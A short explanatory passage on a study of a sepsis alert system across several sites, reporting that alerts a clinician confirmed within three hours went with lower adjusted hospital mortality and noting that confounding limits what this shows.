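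How quickly someone responds to an alert may matter more than what the alert looks like. Martin-Loeches and Cai describe a study of a sepsis warning system that monitored 590,736 patients at several sites. Among patients with an alert, the adjusted hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Clinicians may have confirmed the clearest cases fastest, and those patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, so we can't tell from this comparison how many deaths faster confirmation would prevent.
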